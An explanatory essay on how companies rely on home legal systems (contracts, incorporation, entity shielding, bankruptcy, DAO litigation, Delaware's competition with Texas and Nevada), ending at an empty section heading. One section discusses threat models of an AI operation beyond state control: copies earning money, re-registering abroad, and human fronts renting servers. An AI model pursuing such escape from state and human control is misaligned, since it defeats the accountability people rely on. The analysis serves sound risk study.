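# Why companies depend on home legal systems, and which legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose

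## What a company needs from a legal system

A company is an organisation that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It gets these abilities from the law of some state, and it also relies on states when a customer does not pay, a supplier does not deliver or two creditors claim the same machine. A legal system supplies the rules for settling such disputes, and the courts and officials who make people comply with the outcomes.

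Large companies work across many legal systems. Within limits, they can choose which state's law they are formed under, which state's law governs their contracts, and which court or tribunal hears their disputes. Even with these choices, they still rely on states, and following one large purchase from beginning to end shows what states provide.

### One purchase, from charter to seizure

Suppose a cloud-computing company buys $50 million of servers from a manufacturer in South Korea. The buyer is incorporated in the US state of Delaware and has a data centre in Virginia, bank accounts in several countries and an Irish subsidiary that reports much of the group's profit. The supplier ships first and gives the buyer six months to pay. These are ordinary business arrangements.

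The first legal service comes long before the sale, when the buyer's founders file its charter in Delaware. The filing makes the company a legal person, which is any human being or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), a law review article about companies that software might control, lists the rights that come with that status in the United States. Besides property and contract rights, they include privacy, representation by a lawyer and protection from unreasonable searches. The Korean supplier benefits because it deals with one buyer, and the shareholders' personal creditors cannot reach that buyer's assets.

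The two companies then sign a contract that names a governing law, which is the body of law used to interpret it, and a forum, which is the court or tribunal that will decide any dispute. These are separate choices, because a court in one place can apply the law of another. Here the parties pick New York for both. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein call contracts the law's fundamental tool for credible commitment, because they let a buyer deal with a seller without fearing that the seller will take the money and run. In a sale on credit, the supplier bears the risk instead. Here it delivers its goods six months before it is paid, and without a legal remedy it would have good reason to ask for cash first.

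When the servers reach Virginia, sales and property law settle who owns them and who would have borne the loss if a container had gone overboard. The supplier may also have bargained for a security interest, a right to take the servers and sell them if the buyer doesn't pay. This right is worth little unless it binds people who never signed the contract, such as a bank that has also lent to the buyer. The Columbia law professor Katharina Pistor makes this point about property in general in *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of her 2019 book on law and wealth. Two parties can bind each other by agreement, but they need a powerful third party to bind everyone else.

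After six months, the buyer still has not paid. Most sales never get this far. Pistor (2022) observes in *Legal coding beyond capital?* that almost all parties keep almost all of their contractual obligations almost all of the time, and that a party who suffers a breach may choose not to sue because a lawsuit is too expensive or its outcome too uncertain. With $50 million at stake, the supplier sues and asks the New York court for a binding decision, called a judgment. If the contract had sent disputes to arbitration, private arbitrators would have issued a binding decision called an award.

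The last service is enforcement, the use of state power to make a losing party pay, usually by seizing assets. Officials in New York have no authority to enter a building in Virginia, so the supplier takes its judgment to a Virginia court, whose officers can seize the servers or other property there. If the buyer's cash is in a bank abroad, the supplier also has to persuade that country's courts to enforce the judgment. The earlier choice of forum matters here because, according to Pistor, most countries hesitate to enforce foreign courts' rulings without further scrutiny, but most will enforce a foreign arbitral award unless the arbitrators broke basic procedural rules or the result offends the country's public policy.

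A court order to pay does not help much if the buyer is insolvent, because the buyer does not have enough to pay everyone it owes. Without a rule for dividing what there is, the first creditor to arrive takes everything, which Pistor notes was common practice before bankruptcy law. Most bankruptcy codes now rank claims. Owners take back their property, secured creditors sell their collateral, and unsecured creditors share the rest in proportion to their claims.

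A hypothetical example shows what the ranking is worth. Suppose the buyer owes the supplier $50 million for servers and owes a bank $100 million on an unsecured loan. The servers would resell for $30 million, and the buyer's other assets would fetch another $30 million. If the supplier has no security either, the two creditors share $60 million against claims of $150 million. Each receives 40 cents on the dollar, so the supplier gets $20 million. With a security interest in the servers, the supplier first collects the $30 million from their sale. It is still owed $20 million, and it shares the other $30 million with the bank at 25 cents on the dollar, which gives it another $5 million. The supplier ends up with $35 million instead of $20 million, and the extra $15 million comes out of the bank's share. The bank never agreed to this, but it accepts the loss because a bankruptcy court would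 impose it anyway.

The parties can choose which country's law governs the other services, but not bankruptcy. ProMarket's *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality*, a summary of Pistor's argument, describes bankruptcy law as the only one of the main legal building blocks of capital that remains mandatory local law. It adds that well-organised firms have nevertheless lobbied most countries into adapting their bankruptcy statutes to the firms' contracts.

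### Profits, charters and police

The buyer in this example is in Ireland, Delaware and Virginia, each in a different sense. Arguments about multinationals escaping national control often conflate these senses.

The buyer books its profits in Ireland. A group of companies can change where it books profits largely through its accounts. *Law, Wealth, and Inequality* (Pistor, 2022) describes firms that avoid regulation by moving their accounting business elsewhere, but not necessarily their real business. Such a move may greatly reduce a tax bill, but it does not move any servers. The Korean supplier has no reason to worry about its claim unless cash leaves along with the profits.

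The buyer is chartered in Delaware, but a company does not need a factory or even an office in the state that charters it. LoPucki describes a landmark 1999 decision by the European Court of Justice about a company formed in the United Kingdom, where it had no operations. The court held that the company could conduct its only business in Denmark, regardless of Danish law. American states are about as permissive toward one another's companies. They ask an outside corporation to identify itself, name an agent to accept legal papers, and pay a fee.

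The servers are in Virginia, so the supplier's claim to them ultimately depends on Virginia's courts and police. LoPucki, who thinks companies can change regulators quickly and easily, accepts that a government can seize any assets and operations that stay on its territory, and that the company therefore remains subject to that government in practice. If the buyer moved the servers out of Virginia, they would be in some other state's territory, and the buyer would want that state's police to protect them from thieves.

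None of these places has to be the company's home in the everyday sense. Adam Smith thought a merchant preferred to invest near home partly because he knew the laws of the country where he would have to seek redress if someone deceived him. Pistor quotes the passage and argues that it no longer describes business, because entrepreneurs can now use a foreign state's contract or company law without moving themselves or their goods, as long as at least one state will back the arrangement. On this account, companies still depend on states as much as Smith's merchant did, but they have far more choice over which ones.

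### Capital as an asset plus a legal code

Pistor built a general theory on this dependence, arguing that capital has two ingredients, an asset and a legal code. The asset can be almost anything, such as land, a building, a promise of future payment or an idea for a drug. Lawyers turn it into capital by applying a few legal devices that have changed little over the centuries, chiefly contract, property, collateral, trusts, company law and bankruptcy law.

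These devices give an asset up to four qualities. Priority ranks one claim above another, as the security interest did for the supplier's $30 million. Durability makes a claim last, for instance by protecting a company's assets from its shareholders' creditors for as long as the company exists. Universality makes a claim enforceable against strangers as well as the other party. Convertibility lets the holder of a financial asset exchange it for state money when there are no private buyers, which matters because only state money reliably keeps its face value.

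English law and New York State law dominate the coding of capital around the world, and most of the hundred largest law firms are based in London or New York. In *The Code of Capital*, Pistor calls other countries "rule-takers" because they enforce legal choices made elsewhere. She concludes that globalisation does not happen outside the law. A few national legal systems have extended their reach far beyond their own borders, and other states' courts and bailiffs help enforce their rules.

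The step from law to force matters most for the server purchase, even though nearly everyone keeps nearly every contract without a court. Pistor accepts that a credible threat of enforcement rarely has to be carried out, and that close-knit groups can keep order by shaming or expelling members. She writes that law would be trivial if the world held only simple deals between two parties. Her case rests on what happens when several people claim the same asset and the debtor cannot satisfy them all. Members of a group will help enforce one another's rights when they expect to need the same help later, and this works best among people with similar assets. A bank that stands to lose $15 million to a server manufacturer it has never met has little reason to give up its claim out of goodwill.

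Wansleben (2020), in *Capitalization and its Legal Friends*, disputes her larger claim that legal coding explains who is rich, arguing that she exaggerates what law does on its own. Her evidence comes from particular cases, such as the bank Lehman Brothers, which used Delaware's flexible company law to set up many subsidiaries and let its shareholders profit from risks they did not fully carry. Wansleben doubts that such cases, in which the winners and losers are small groups of shareholders and lenders, can explain rising inequality across whole countries. Tax policy, weaker unions, concentrated industries and the class background of wealth managers also help explain it, and law firms work alongside these forces.

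The argument that tax policy made the rich richer is a strong objection to a theory of inequality, but a much weaker one to the narrower claim that large creditors need a state to enforce their claims. A person can accept that argument and still expect the Korean supplier to need a Virginia court.

In a review of the book, Mulligan makes a different complaint that is more relevant to the server purchase. Mulligan points out that economists ordinarily use "capital" for the things a firm produces with, such as wood, steel, warehouses and cash, and finds that Pistor leaves the link between capital and law obscure. Servers are capital in that ordinary sense. They run programs for anyone who has possession of them and a supply of electricity, whether or not a court would call that person the owner. Pistor allows for something similar when she says that land produces food without any legal coding,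 while financial instruments exist only in law. The purchase involves one asset of each kind: the buyer holds $50 million of machines, and the supplier holds a promise of $50 million. If every court closed, the machines would still work, but the supplier would receive only what the buyer chose to pay.

### Why the question arises for AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that if multinationals can escape national control, large populations of AI copies could too, and faster. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, estimates how large such a population could be. It assumes that around 2036 someone trains a system able to do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and the copies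 could earn money and rent more machines. In the closest legal version of the argument, LoPucki claims that a company no human controls could copy its software across borders, move its assets and re-register under a friendlier government. LoPucki assumes, without trying to prove it, that governments would fail to regulate the software directly.

Companies are an imperfect model for an AI operation beyond state control. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that they outperform individuals only on work that many people can divide among themselves. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that the record of companies can also count against fears about AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to her on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this record may partly reflect what governments permit, since no government would let a large corporation keep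 its own nuclear weapons. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), however, recounts how the British East India Company began as a chartered trading firm and acquired its own army, taxes and laws, eventually supplying for itself the force that other companies rely on a state to provide.

One reply to the argument is that companies that escape one state's rules do so by relying on another's. A multinational that moves its charter keeps its property, its contracts and its claims on debtors. AI systems hold none of these in their own right today, and Salib and Goldstein describe contracts between people and AI systems under present law as "unenforceable at best". One difficulty for this reply is that an unrecognised operation could act through fronts, meaning people or companies that the law does recognise. The Cold Takes post describes a scenario in which human allies rent property and servers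 on the AI systems' behalf.

The hard case is an AI operation beyond state control. This means one or more AI systems that run, earn and spend with no answerable person or company that a state can compel. Even a hundred million copies running in a company's own data centres would not qualify, because a court can still order the company to pay its debts or switch the copies off. If an operation with no such company behind it wanted to buy the same $50 million of servers, the supplier would first have to work out whom it was selling to.

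## Incorporation: how a charter makes a company a separate owner

With the Delaware company, the supplier can answer that question by looking up one document, the certificate of incorporation, or charter. It names a legal person that can own the servers and owe the $50 million.

### Filing the certificate

Delaware lets any person or organisation form a corporation there, wherever they live or were formed. The founders write a short certificate giving the company's name, its purpose (which can be any lawful business) and the number of shares it may issue. They also name a registered agent, a person or firm with a Delaware address who accepts legal papers for the company. A company with no office in Delaware usually pays a specialist firm to act as its agent. The founders sign the certificate and send it to the Secretary of State. Delaware charges $25 for the certificate, plus a tax based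 on the number of shares and some smaller charges.

Under FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106. Commencement of corporate existence*, the founders and their successors are "a body corporate" from the date of filing. Before that date, a founder who signed for the servers would have bought them personally and owed the price. Afterward, an officer can sign in the company's name, so that the company owns the servers and owes the price. This remains true if the founders sell their shares or die.

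The state can also end a company by repealing its charter. Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 866* records a proclamation by Russell W. Peterson, governor from 1969 to 1973, that repealed the charters of listed companies that had not paid their taxes for two years.

### Limited liability and entity shielding

Owning property separately would be little use to the supplier if the founders' other creditors could still take what the company owns. Company law prevents this through entity shielding, which stops an owner's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets. A shareholder's mortgage lender, for example, cannot take the servers. Owners also have limited liability, which means the company's creditors cannot collect its debts from them, so the supplier cannot take a shareholder's house.

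Limited liability is by far the better known of the two, but Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that it is secondary. Companies have operated without full limited liability. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable for a company's unpaid debts in proportion to their holdings, so the owner of 5% of the shares owed 5% of the shortfall.

Owners could also get much of the protection of limited liability by contract. A business could write into every purchase order that the seller will seek payment only from the business's assets. The seller can read the clause and refuse it or charge more. Clauses like this would bind suppliers, lenders and customers, but not a stranger, such as a visitor injured in the data centre.

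Entity shielding is much harder to get this way, because it restricts people who aren't part of the deal. Suppose a founder runs the business in her own name and promises the Korean supplier first claim on the servers. Her mortgage lender and credit card company never agreed to that, and by default they have an equal claim on everything she owns. To keep her promise, she would need a waiver from every personal creditor, including future ones, and each waiver would have to define a pool of business assets that changes daily.

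The supplier could not easily check that she had obtained the waivers. If she broke her promise, the supplier could sue her, but it would have no claim against a lender who had signed nothing. She would be most tempted to break it when the business was failing, because she would need new loans and lenders would want a claim on everything. Adding owners makes this worse, because each of a thousand co-owners has personal creditors and bears only a small part of the harm from failing to get a waiver.

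Company law solves the problem by imposing the same term on every personal creditor, whether or not they have heard of the company. Hansmann and Kraakman stress that the term has to be mandatory, because if owners could waive it, the supplier would again have to check for waivers. They consider entity shielding the only basic feature of a firm that contracts could not feasibly supply. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, reopens the question but describes theirs as the dominant view among business law scholars. Entity shielding is expensive even for a state to provide. In *Evolution of Organizations*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire argue that the cost of enacting and enforcing workable rules partly explains why small businesses in earlier times were seldom separate legal entities.

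### The servers when a founder goes bankrupt

To see what the supplier gains, suppose one founder owns the whole business, which has $50 million of servers and $30 million of other assets. Its only debt is an unsecured $50 million that it owes the supplier. The founder has also borrowed $50 million from a private bank for a property deal and lost all of it.

Without a company, the founder owns the servers, so the private bank can have them seized even though the supplier has not yet been paid for them. Suppose the founder goes bankrupt with $80 million of assets and owes the bank and the supplier $50 million each. Their claims rank equally, so each gets $40 million, and the supplier loses $10 million because of a property deal it knew nothing about.

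If a company owns the servers, the bank can take only the founder's shares. These are worth $30 million, which is what remains after the supplier is paid its $50 million. As the new sole shareholder, the bank could vote to close the company and sell everything, but the supplier would still be paid in full first. The bank therefore gets $10 million less than it would without a company. It could have allowed for that when it made the loan by checking whether the founder owned servers or only shares.

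A partnership falls between these two cases. The table follows Hansmann and Kraakman's account of American law as it stood in 2000.

| Owner of the servers | Can a bankrupt founder's personal bank take them? | Can the supplier collect from the founder's other property? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Yes, on equal terms with the supplier | Yes |
| A partnership that any partner can end | It can generally force a sale, but the partnership's creditors collect first | Yes, on equal terms with the personal bank if both founder and partnership are insolvent |
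| A corporation | No, but it can take the founder's shares | No |

Companies use the same rules to divide a single group into subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm that owns both hotels and oil fields. If each business is a separate subsidiary, a company that sells linen to the hotels does not have to follow the oil market and will probably offer credit on better terms.

The Korean supplier may find this arrangement less helpful. Its contract is with the Delaware parent, so it can reach the parent's shares in the Irish subsidiary but not the subsidiary's cash, which belongs to a separate legal person with its own creditors. A group in trouble may also be tempted to move assets out of the company that owes the money. Courts can reverse some of these transfers and occasionally make an owner pay despite limited liability, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider these protections far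 from perfect.

### How other places treat the charter

Virginia's courts accept that the buyer exists and owns the servers, even though it was incorporated in Delaware. They also apply Delaware law to the company's internal arrangements. Under this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. Without it, a company operating in all fifty states could face a different rule in each on how to elect its board.

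In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court decided which state's law governed a shareholder vote on a merger. Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to the merger. VantagePoint, an investor that held most of one class of its shares, argued that Examen did enough business in California for California law to apply. Under that law, VantagePoint's class would have voted separately and could have blocked the merger. The court held that only Delaware law applied, so the class did not get a separate vote and VantagePoint could not block the merger.

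The doctrine does not cover the company's dealings with outsiders. Virginia's property, safety and employment laws apply to a data centre in Virginia, whichever state chartered its owner.

Host states also decide whether to recognise a foreign company, and some have refused. German courts traditionally applied the law of the place from which a company was run. In the *Überseering* case, a Dutch company that owned land in Düsseldorf sued a builder over defective work there. The German courts found that the company had moved its head office to Germany without reincorporating under German law, and they held that it could not sue, even though its Dutch charter was valid. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Germany had to recognise the company.

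A company can also change its home state by filing documents. Delaware lets an entity formed outside the United States file a certificate of domestication and become a Delaware corporation.

### What an offshore charter changes

Suppose the buyer had incorporated in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands instead. Both are British overseas territories with company law derived largely from English law, and neither would tax the company's profits. Local law would govern the directors' duties and the shareholders' rights, and shareholders would normally take disputes about them to local courts. Final appeals from both territories go to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, where most of the judges also sit on the UK Supreme Court.

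China Shanshui Cement, for instance, makes cement in mainland China and lists its shares in Hong Kong, but its charter is from the Cayman Islands. One of its shareholders, Tianrui, complained that the directors had diluted its stake by issuing new shares for an improper purpose. The dispute went through the Cayman courts to the Privy Council, which ruled in 2024 that a shareholder could bring such a claim against the company itself.

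An offshore charter would change much less for the server purchase. The machines would still be in Virginia, and New York law would still govern the contract. The United States would still tax profits from business done there, though the group might owe less on profits earned elsewhere. The buyer would still depend on a legal system to determine who its directors are and what its shareholders own, but that system would be the offshore jurisdiction's instead of Delaware's, with final appeals decided by judges in London.

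### Groups that went without a charter

Some groups have tried to run a business without a charter. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group run by blockchain software. Members use tokens to vote on proposals, and in theory the software counts the votes and carries out the result. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies because members' voting power depends on how many tokens they own.

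The Ooki DAO grew out of an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to a DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO in 2022 and alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach. A Delaware company would have had a registered agent to receive the court papers. The CFTC could find nobody to accept them for the DAO, so it posted them in the DAO's help chat box and online forum, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. The court accepted this as proper notice.

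Several industry groups told the court that the DAO was a technology, not an entity. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* recounts that the court rejected this argument in December 2022 and held that the DAO could be sued. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 Judge William Orrick of the federal court in Northern California entered a default judgment against it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), he held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break commodities law. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the removal of the DAO's website.

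Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that the CFTC called the decision "precedent-setting". Legal experts quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* were more cautious, because default judgments carry limited weight as precedent. Although the DAO did not contest the case, four outside groups filed briefs on whether a DAO could be sued. The judgment was against the DAO alone and did not order any member to pay. That March, however, another federal judge in California had let negligence claims over the same software proceed against alleged members of the DAO, on the theory that they were partners and could each be liable.

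The question of members' liability came up again in a lawsuit against Lido, a DAO that pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help validate transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities, along with four investment firms that had bought tokens. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court and argued that Lido was only software, an argument the investment firms did not make. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, pointing out that Lido had hired more than 70 employees.

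In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), from the same federal court as the Ooki judgment, the judge held that Samuels had adequately alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to, and each general partner can be liable for all of its debts. The judge let the case proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly helped run the DAO, but dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, which had allegedly done little more than buy tokens. Paradigm had bought 10% of all the tokens. A 10% shareholder in a Delaware corporation would ordinarily risk only the price of the shares, but Paradigm could owe everything that Samuels and a class of other buyers recover.

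Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, on an Australian island territory and at an unknown address, but the court applied California law because, under the federal rules, the law of the state where the court sits decides whether an unincorporated group can be sued. A group with no charter may therefore have to accept the law of whichever state it is sued in, whereas Delaware law still applies to a Delaware company when it does business elsewhere.

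The Lido ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. He left open whether the partnership included only the founders, only large holders or everyone who held a token. A buyer who became a partner by accident could face almost unlimited liability for the DAO's earlier conduct. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that this risk would put people off buying tokens. Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports a September 2025 ruling that any right to move the case to arbitration had been lost through delay.

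Software can give a DAO something close to entity shielding. A member's personal creditors may be able to take the member's tokens, but they cannot easily reach a shared treasury whose code releases money only after a vote. The code protects only assets held on a blockchain, so it would not protect servers in Virginia. It also does not limit the members' liability.

Several DAOs have since sought a legal form from the state. In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It is a legal person with at least 100 members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. The Uniswap Foundation's *Establish Uniswap Governance as “DUNI,” a Wyoming DUNA* proposed one for the token holders who govern Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on Ethereum. The DUNA would let them sign contracts, hire service providers and deal with taxes,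 and it was meant to protect members from liability. According to Blockworks' *Uniswap vote opens on Wyoming DUNA*, the software, token and voting process would stay the same. The token holders approved the plan, but a court outside Wyoming would still have to decide whether to respect the members' protection from liability.

Argentina's Senate was debating a legal framework for DAOs in August 2026, and *Qué es una DAO y cuáles son sus dos antecedentes globales* (Medina, 2026) names Wyoming and the Cayman Islands as the main precedents. That October, Aave, a large cryptocurrency lending protocol, proposed creating a Cayman foundation with no members. *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property* (Jones, 2026) reports that the foundation would hold the protocol's intellectual property, with trademarks, internet domains and code to follow in later phases. Aave's software can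 hold and lend cryptocurrency without a charter, but a trademark registry must record a legal person as the owner.

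## Why most large American companies stay in Delaware

A company can incorporate in any of the fifty states, and most large American companies choose Delaware, which has about a million people. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, have their legal home there, according to the state's *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report*. Since 2024, however, Tesla, Dell and Coinbase have moved their legal homes to Texas.

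### What Delaware offers

Every state offers entity shielding and limited liability, so these cannot explain why companies choose Delaware. States differ more in how they handle disputes inside a company. Suppose the founder of the company that bought the servers holds 40% of its votes. The founder also privately owns a smaller data-centre business and wants the company to buy it for $500 million. Before agreeing, the directors need to know whether other shareholders could sue over the price and what a judge would ask.

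In Delaware, such a case goes to the Court of Chancery, which has no juries and specialises in company disputes. Its judges serve twelve-year terms and explain their decisions in detailed written opinions. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. After a century of such cases, a lawyer can usually find a ruling on a similar deal and advise the directors without waiting for a lawsuit. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* describes Delaware as "decades ahead" of Texas and Nevada in case law, even though the firm's partners helped write Texas's new company law.

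The legislature also updates the company statute every year. Lawyers do most of the drafting through the Corporation Law Council. In November 2026 the council took up shareholders' right to put nonbinding proposals on a company's ballot. Delaware had left that question to federal rules for more than 80 years, according to Hunter (2026) in *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game*.

Lawyers and investors outside Delaware know its law too. Edwards and Chatman (2026), in *How Misinformation Is Muddying the Dexit Debate*, describe it as a common language among American business lawyers. A California start-up and a New York investor can both use it without learning each other's state law. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), Delaware's secretary of state told a budget meeting that the standard forms for venture capital deals still require Delaware law.

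The largest corporations pay Delaware at most $250,000 a year for all this, a trivial sum for a company making $500 million acquisitions.

### Why other states have struggled to compete

Another state could easily copy Delaware's company statute, but the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that it could not so easily copy Delaware's incentive to keep its promises. A company that moves its charter is exposed if the state later changes the rules, and Delaware has a lot to lose by changing them. Its dependence on company fees, in a phrase that Justin Fox quotes in Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". Business taxes and fees supplied 26.6% of Delaware's net revenue in the year to June 2026, whereas Texas does not list its income from incorporations separately. Delaware's constitution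 adds a second safeguard by requiring a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers to change the company statute.

Michael Klausner argued in *Corporations, Corporate Law, and Networks of Contracts* (1995) that Delaware law becomes more useful to each company as more companies use it. Each additional company brings more disputes for the courts to settle and more lawyers who know how the courts have ruled. A company that leaves on its own gives up these benefits, even if its new state has better rules. If he is right, Delaware could keep its lead for a long time without having the best law.

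Critics doubt that Delaware's lead reflects much benefit to shareholders. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, argued in 1974 that states compete by pleasing managers, since managers propose where to incorporate. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers would have a reason to choose good rules, because investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad ones. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) questioned whether states competed much at all. They found that states other than Delaware stood to earn little from attracting public companies and made little effort to do so.

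These explanations can all be partly true. Romano's theory explains why Delaware works hard to keep companies incorporated there, but a promise to the people who choose the state might please a founder and worry other shareholders. Share prices are one way to check who benefits.

### What studies of company value have found

Robert Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared the Tobin's Q of listed American companies between 1981 and 1996. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After adjusting for factors such as size, industry and profitability, he found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than companies chartered elsewhere. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids. Daines suggested that Delaware law made companies easier to sell, which would raise share prices because buyers usually pay a premium.

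Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) extended the comparison to 2002 and separated small companies from large ones. Small Delaware companies were worth more than those incorporated elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterward. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

Subramanian's result makes it hard to claim that a Delaware charter adds 5% to the value of a large company today, but it does not show that Delaware law is useless. Companies choose their home states, and one that would gain little from Delaware may stay where it is, so comparisons between companies in different states cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the reasons for choosing it.

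The effect of company law on a company's value is easier to isolate when the law changes after companies have chosen their state. In 2017, Nevada passed a law that weakened the priority of shareholders' interests. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the costs of weakening shareholder primacy?*, compared affected companies with others before and after the law passed, and found that the affected companies lost more than 4% of their value. This suggests that investors care about company law, at least when it changes to their disadvantage.

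### The Tesla ruling and Delaware's response

Delaware's current troubles began with a dispute over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved stock options for Musk that were eventually worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued on the company's behalf. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, cancelled the options. She found that Musk, despite holding only 21.9% of the shares, controlled Tesla for this transaction because of that stake, his jobs at the company and his close ties to the directors who negotiated with him.

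Musk told his followers never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. Its shareholders also approved the pay package again, but McCormick ruled in December 2024 that a later vote could not reinstate it. She awarded $345 million to the lawyers who had brought the case.

Other rulings that year unsettled companies with powerful founders. The investment bank Moelis had signed a contract that required its board to get the founder's approval for many decisions. Such contracts were common, but the Court of Chancery refused to enforce parts of this one, saying that "market practice is not law". The legislature responded with a bill that allowed such contracts. The bill became law less than two months after its introduction, according to *“DExit” in Review*, a Legal 500 article by the law firm Cravath.

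The founder with 40% of the votes is on both sides of the data-centre purchase, so a judge would ordinarily ask whether the price and the negotiations were fair. In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the dating company Match, that a company dealing with its controlling shareholder could avoid this review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the shareholders with no stake in the deal approved it. With both approvals, the judge would apply the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that a board makes honestly and with care.

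Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, requires only one of the two approvals in most such deals. Companies still need both when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. Under the law, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder, so a founder with Musk's 21.9% would not be one. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's sponsor expected it to "dramatically stem the tide" of departures.

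Investors may have been less pleased with the bill. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares how shares in the 1,000 largest Delaware companies and the 1,000 largest American companies chartered elsewhere performed around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware group did 1.4% worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Delaware companies in which one shareholder or group held more than 15% of the votes did 1.5% worse than other Delaware companies.

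Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva (2025) studied the same question in *Were shareholders harmed by Senate Bill 21’s amendments* and found no discernible effect. Anything else that moved prices that week could distort the comparison with other states. The larger fall at companies with powerful shareholders is better evidence of harm, because the new rules matter most at those companies. But many founder-controlled companies are in technology, and bad news for that sector could produce a similar pattern.

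The courts later settled both the pay case and the challenge to SB 21. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay package and cut the lawyers' fee. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, explains that a court should cancel a deal only if it can return everyone to where they started, and Musk had already done the work. The justices had "varying views" on whether he and the directors had broken their duties, and left the question undecided.

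In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a shareholder of an energy company argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power over unfair deals and could not apply to claims that arose before it passed. The state intervened in the appeal, and on 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on both points.

Romano's theory predicts much of this. Delaware's legislature acted twice in two years when important customers complained. But SB 21 took away protections that minority shareholders had when they bought their shares, and the court allowed the change to apply retroactively. Delaware seems most committed to the people who can move a company to another state.

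### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas and Nevada compete by writing more protection for directors into their statutes and leaving judges less discretion. Nevada's Assembly Bill 239, from May 2025, shields directors and officers from liability except for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. If the server buyer were a Nevada corporation, a court would presume that the $500 million purchase was fair if directors with no stake in it had approved it, even though the founder controlled the company.

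Texas's Senate Bill 29, also from 2025, lets a company restrict derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. The company can require the people suing to hold a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of its shares. Tesla has adopted a threshold under this law. It was worth about $582 billion when it moved, so a 3% stake would have been worth more than $17 billion, far more than Tornetta's nine shares.

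Both states are also building specialised courts. The Texas Business Court opened in September 2024. In *Is “DExit” real?*, Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers count 192 cases and 42 written opinions in the court's first year, and describe one dispute in which a judge issued five substantial opinions in nine months. Nevada has had business divisions with elected judges in its ordinary courts since 2000. Its legislature wants a separate court with appointed judges, which would require amending the state constitution.

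Texas shows why Romano thought commitment mattered. Its Business Court judges serve two-year terms, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor in November 2026, will choose the court's judges in 2028. In the same election, voters replaced all three Republican appointees on the appeals court that hears business cases. Fox expects these changes to strengthen Delaware's position. The new judges may be as predictable as the old ones, but a company that moved to Texas for its current judges cannot count on keeping them.

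### Which companies have left

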